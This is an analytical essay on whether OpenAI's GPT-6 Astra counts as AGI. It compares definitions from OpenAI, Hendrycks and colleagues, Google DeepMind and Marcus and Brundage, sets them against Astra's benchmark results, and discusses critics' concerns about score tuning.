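Earlier in 2026, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed. He was then defining it as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app doesn't last, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) calls a modest definition. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. If AGI already existed by that definition, Astra can't have marked its arrival, so in September he presumably meant something more demanding.

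A claim about an "era" is hard to test. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) compares the AGI era to the smartphone era, which began with phones that lacked many features phones have today. On this view, Astra could begin the AGI era without being AGI, and only later events could show whether it had. Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year, when he described himself as "70 to 80% there". R&D World quotes him as expecting an AGI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Critics could test whether Astra fits that description by looking for ordinary computer tasks it can't do.

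### OpenAI's definition and the evidence from work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. This differs from skill at unseen tasks because it doesn't matter how the system learned the work. A machine with thousands of separately prepared skills could meet this definition, as it could meet Gubrud's. A system that could learn any job from the manual in a week would not meet it if it ended up slightly worse than the average employee.

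Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that the model is AGI. The materials do include scores on several tests of office and technical work.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional tasks from many occupations | 59.3% |
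| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do software engineering and administer computer systems | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business procedures that involve several applications | 41.4% |

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with Astra's 40 minutes. This is clear progress, but the table doesn't compare any of the scores with human scores. A typical professional might score above or below 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Applying the charter's definition would require knowing how well people do in each occupation and how much of the economy's work the tests represent.

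Independent tests of paid work were less favourable. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below Sol's previous position on GDPval-AA v2, which covers workplace tasks in 44 occupations. Astra also did worse than Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. But it scored far higher than Sol in the same harness on ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to learn unfamiliar games.

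The evidence on autonomy is weaker still. In OpenAI's own November figures, agents completed only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Research at an AI company is a small part of the economy, and agents may do better at routine work. But neither the launch scores nor these figures show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work.

### A score built from ten abilities

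Another approach is to compare an AI system with a person, one mental ability at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores tended to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score.

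| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

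The total more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not learn continually from experience. A model with that zero and full marks for everything else would still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a high total can hide a disabling gap. A person who could form no new memories, for example, might pass an exam but couldn't hold down most jobs. The gap lowers the total only slightly because they add the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

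Stratechery's interviewer made a similar point to Brockman, suggesting that AGI might need a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that the important thing is whether a system learns from its users and adapts to them, and that it is a detail whether it stores memories in its weights or in written notes. He said that notes had worked surprisingly well. Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical of such substitutes. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where developers use one of a model's strengths, such as the ability to take in a very long prompt, to cover for a missing ability.

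Brockman is right that the location of the memory shouldn't decide the matter. A tester could give a system a month of work in a company and measure whether it needed fewer corrections in the last week than in the first. If notes alone produced the improvement, the system would still have learned the job in the sense that matters to an employer. But notes preserve facts better than skills, so a model that depends on them may improve much less than a new employee would.

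The 57% is GPT-5's score and doesn't apply to Astra. Astra would probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning, the ability that most directly involves unfamiliar problems. But that ability counts for only a tenth of the total, so a system could score 90% with no skill at unfamiliar problems.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has a list of ten:

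- perception;
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses;
- problem solving;
- social cognition.

For each faculty, testers would give an AI system and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, none of which had appeared in the system's training. They would report where the system fell within the human range on each faculty separately, so a strength in one could not cancel out a gap in another. Learning is one of the faculties, so a system that knows a great deal but has little ability to learn more would do badly on it.

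The framework is a plan for testing, and many of the tests did not exist when it was published. Google held a public competition to design some of them, focusing on the five faculties it thought existing tests covered worst, including learning, attention and social cognition.

### Tasks that nobody put on the list

The psychologists argue that testing a finite list of abilities can establish that a system can do tasks nobody listed, because the list contains abilities rather than tasks. Someone who does well on a few tests of reasoning tends to do well on other reasoning tests, including ones the psychologists never tried. A modest number of tests can therefore predict performance on a much larger number of tasks.

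That prediction is well supported for people but may fail for machines, because a developer can train a model on a million examples of a working-memory test, while a person rarely practises for one. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the original idea of AGI was the ability to adapt and carry skills over to new situations, rather than success on a fixed set of tasks. They were replying to Chen and colleagues' claim in *Nature* that current systems are already generally intelligent.

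Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They specify the kinds of task a system should be able to do instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, and they advise testers to reword questions or write similar new ones in case a developer has trained on the originals. Google DeepMind's held-out tasks serve the same purpose. These precautions catch memorised answers, but a developer can still prepare a model for a particular kind of question, as happened with the ARC puzzles.

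A list is more reliable for finding gaps. If a system cannot store new memories, it will fail unlisted tasks that require them. To get positive evidence, testers could use a system's profile to predict its results on surprise tasks outside the list, then check the predictions. If the profiles predicted machines' results as well as they predict people's, a high score would be good evidence of generality.

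### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of achievements instead of abilities. It comes from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and explain the characters' motives.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
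3. Write engaging short biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, also with little or no help.
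9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no help.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Marcus and Brundage counted success at eight or more as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus thought Astra could do one or two. He complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and that this felt like a corporate takeover of a scientific question. According to Fortune, Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use to train their models, which is a reason to examine Huang's claim carefully but doesn't make it false.

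Astra probably comes closest with video games and proofs. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games from scratch, though they are much simpler than most commercial games. OpenAI also used it to turn a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into a form a computer can check. One success doesn't show that it could do this for every proof in the literature.

To write the biographies and legal briefs, Astra must not invent facts. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, down from 12.2% for Sol. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis also found a large improvement, from 92% to 51%. The rates differ so much that the two tests must measure different things, and even 4.2% is too high for a lawyer to file a brief without checking it.

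The threshold of eight makes this test very demanding. Almost nobody could write a Pulitzer-winning book, an Oscar-winning screenplay or a Nobel-winning paper, and a system that did only the other seven tasks would still fail. A system could therefore fail Marcus and Brundage's test and still have roughly the range of abilities a human has. The film, novel and video game tasks are better tests of generality, because most adults can do them and each requires new material.

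### Which tests anyone had run on Astra

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It noted that none of these tests is generally accepted.

ARC-AGI-3 was the clearest example of a proposed test run directly on Astra. The AGI Society also listed direct results in mathematics, computer use and professional work, and a score of 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. For other tests, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. These tests included Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, and the Lovelace test, in which it must create something its designers cannot explain. For some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence, nobody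 had tested Astra directly.

Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* (2026) reports the AGI Society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet support calling Astra AGI. Missing tests do not count as failures, so new results could change this conclusion even if Astra stays the same.

The AGI Society was also careful to credit each result to the system that produced it. OpenAI announced its proposed Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but an unreleased and more capable model had produced it, and Astra only helped to check it. A company may have one model that does mathematical research, another that runs a shop and a third that controls a robot, without having a single system that can do all three. Definitions of AGI that mention "a system" leave some room for argument, since a company could connect its models and call the result one system. But it would then have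 to count the work of the people who chose and connected the models as help the system received.

### The case that Astra is AGI

Supporters can point first to ARC-AGI-3, where Astra worked out the controls, rules and goal of each unfamiliar game with little help, usually in fewer actions than people needed. This comes close to what Goertzel and Pennachin asked for in 2007, a system that learns to solve problems its makers did not know about.

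Brockman gave Stratechery two examples of Astra reducing the need for task-specific design. OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing "skills", instructions that show a model how to do things the company's way. He said a number of these made Astra's results worse, because the model found better methods of its own. Developers had also been writing a special connector for each program they wanted a model to use, but a model that can read the screen and use a mouse and keyboard no longer needs most of these connectors. Brockman gave no figures for the instructions, and he has an obvious interest in the product, but other companies could check his claim by running Astra with and without their own instructions.

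Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further and dates AGI to the first language models. Musser reports his view that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Language and reasoning are separate in humans, since people who lose language through brain damage can often still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such division. If he is right, Astra improves on earlier AGIs.

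The consultancy Forrester makes a more cautious version of the claim in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which places Astra at the lowest of four stages, "competent AGI". A system at this stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and notices gaps in its knowledge without reliably filling them. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts admit that Astra's learning lasts only for one session and that it still collaborates unreliably. This description of Astra is believable, but it is strange to call a system general when it needs close supervision in a specific domain.

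### The case that it is not

Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and is not persuaded that it is AGI. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is weak, because an AGI of human range would not have to do anything a gifted researcher couldn't. The second is more serious, and Mike Knoop of ARC Prize has a similar one. TNW quotes him as writing that "we lack evidence" to call Astra AGI.

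Knoop sees invention, the planned subject of ARC-AGI-4, as the main thing missing. Bauschard describes a test of invention suggested by Demis Hassabis, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it discovers general relativity. This would be a poor test for AGI, though a good one for a machine physicist, because Einstein is the only person known to have made that discovery.

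A better reason to doubt the claim is that outsiders can't tell how closely Astra's training resembled its tests. Live Science reports that two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspect a different kind of preparation called "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power until it gets the best possible score. Customers then get worse results than the company did, because nobody will tune the prompt that carefully for their task.

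They were responding to figures that OpenAI had changed after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Its ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the public page. That change is probably harmless, since ARC Prize measured both scores itself, the lower at maximum reasoning effort and the higher at a setting called "high". OpenAI chose the higher score, but the difference is trivial.

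The objection about range is harder to answer than either of these. The evidence that Astra can learn without task-specific help comes mainly from small turn-based games, while the evidence about paid work comes from fields where its preparation is unknown and its results are mixed. Later models have strengthened the evidence from games much more than the evidence about paid work. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but it still could not load a washing machine in a simulated home.
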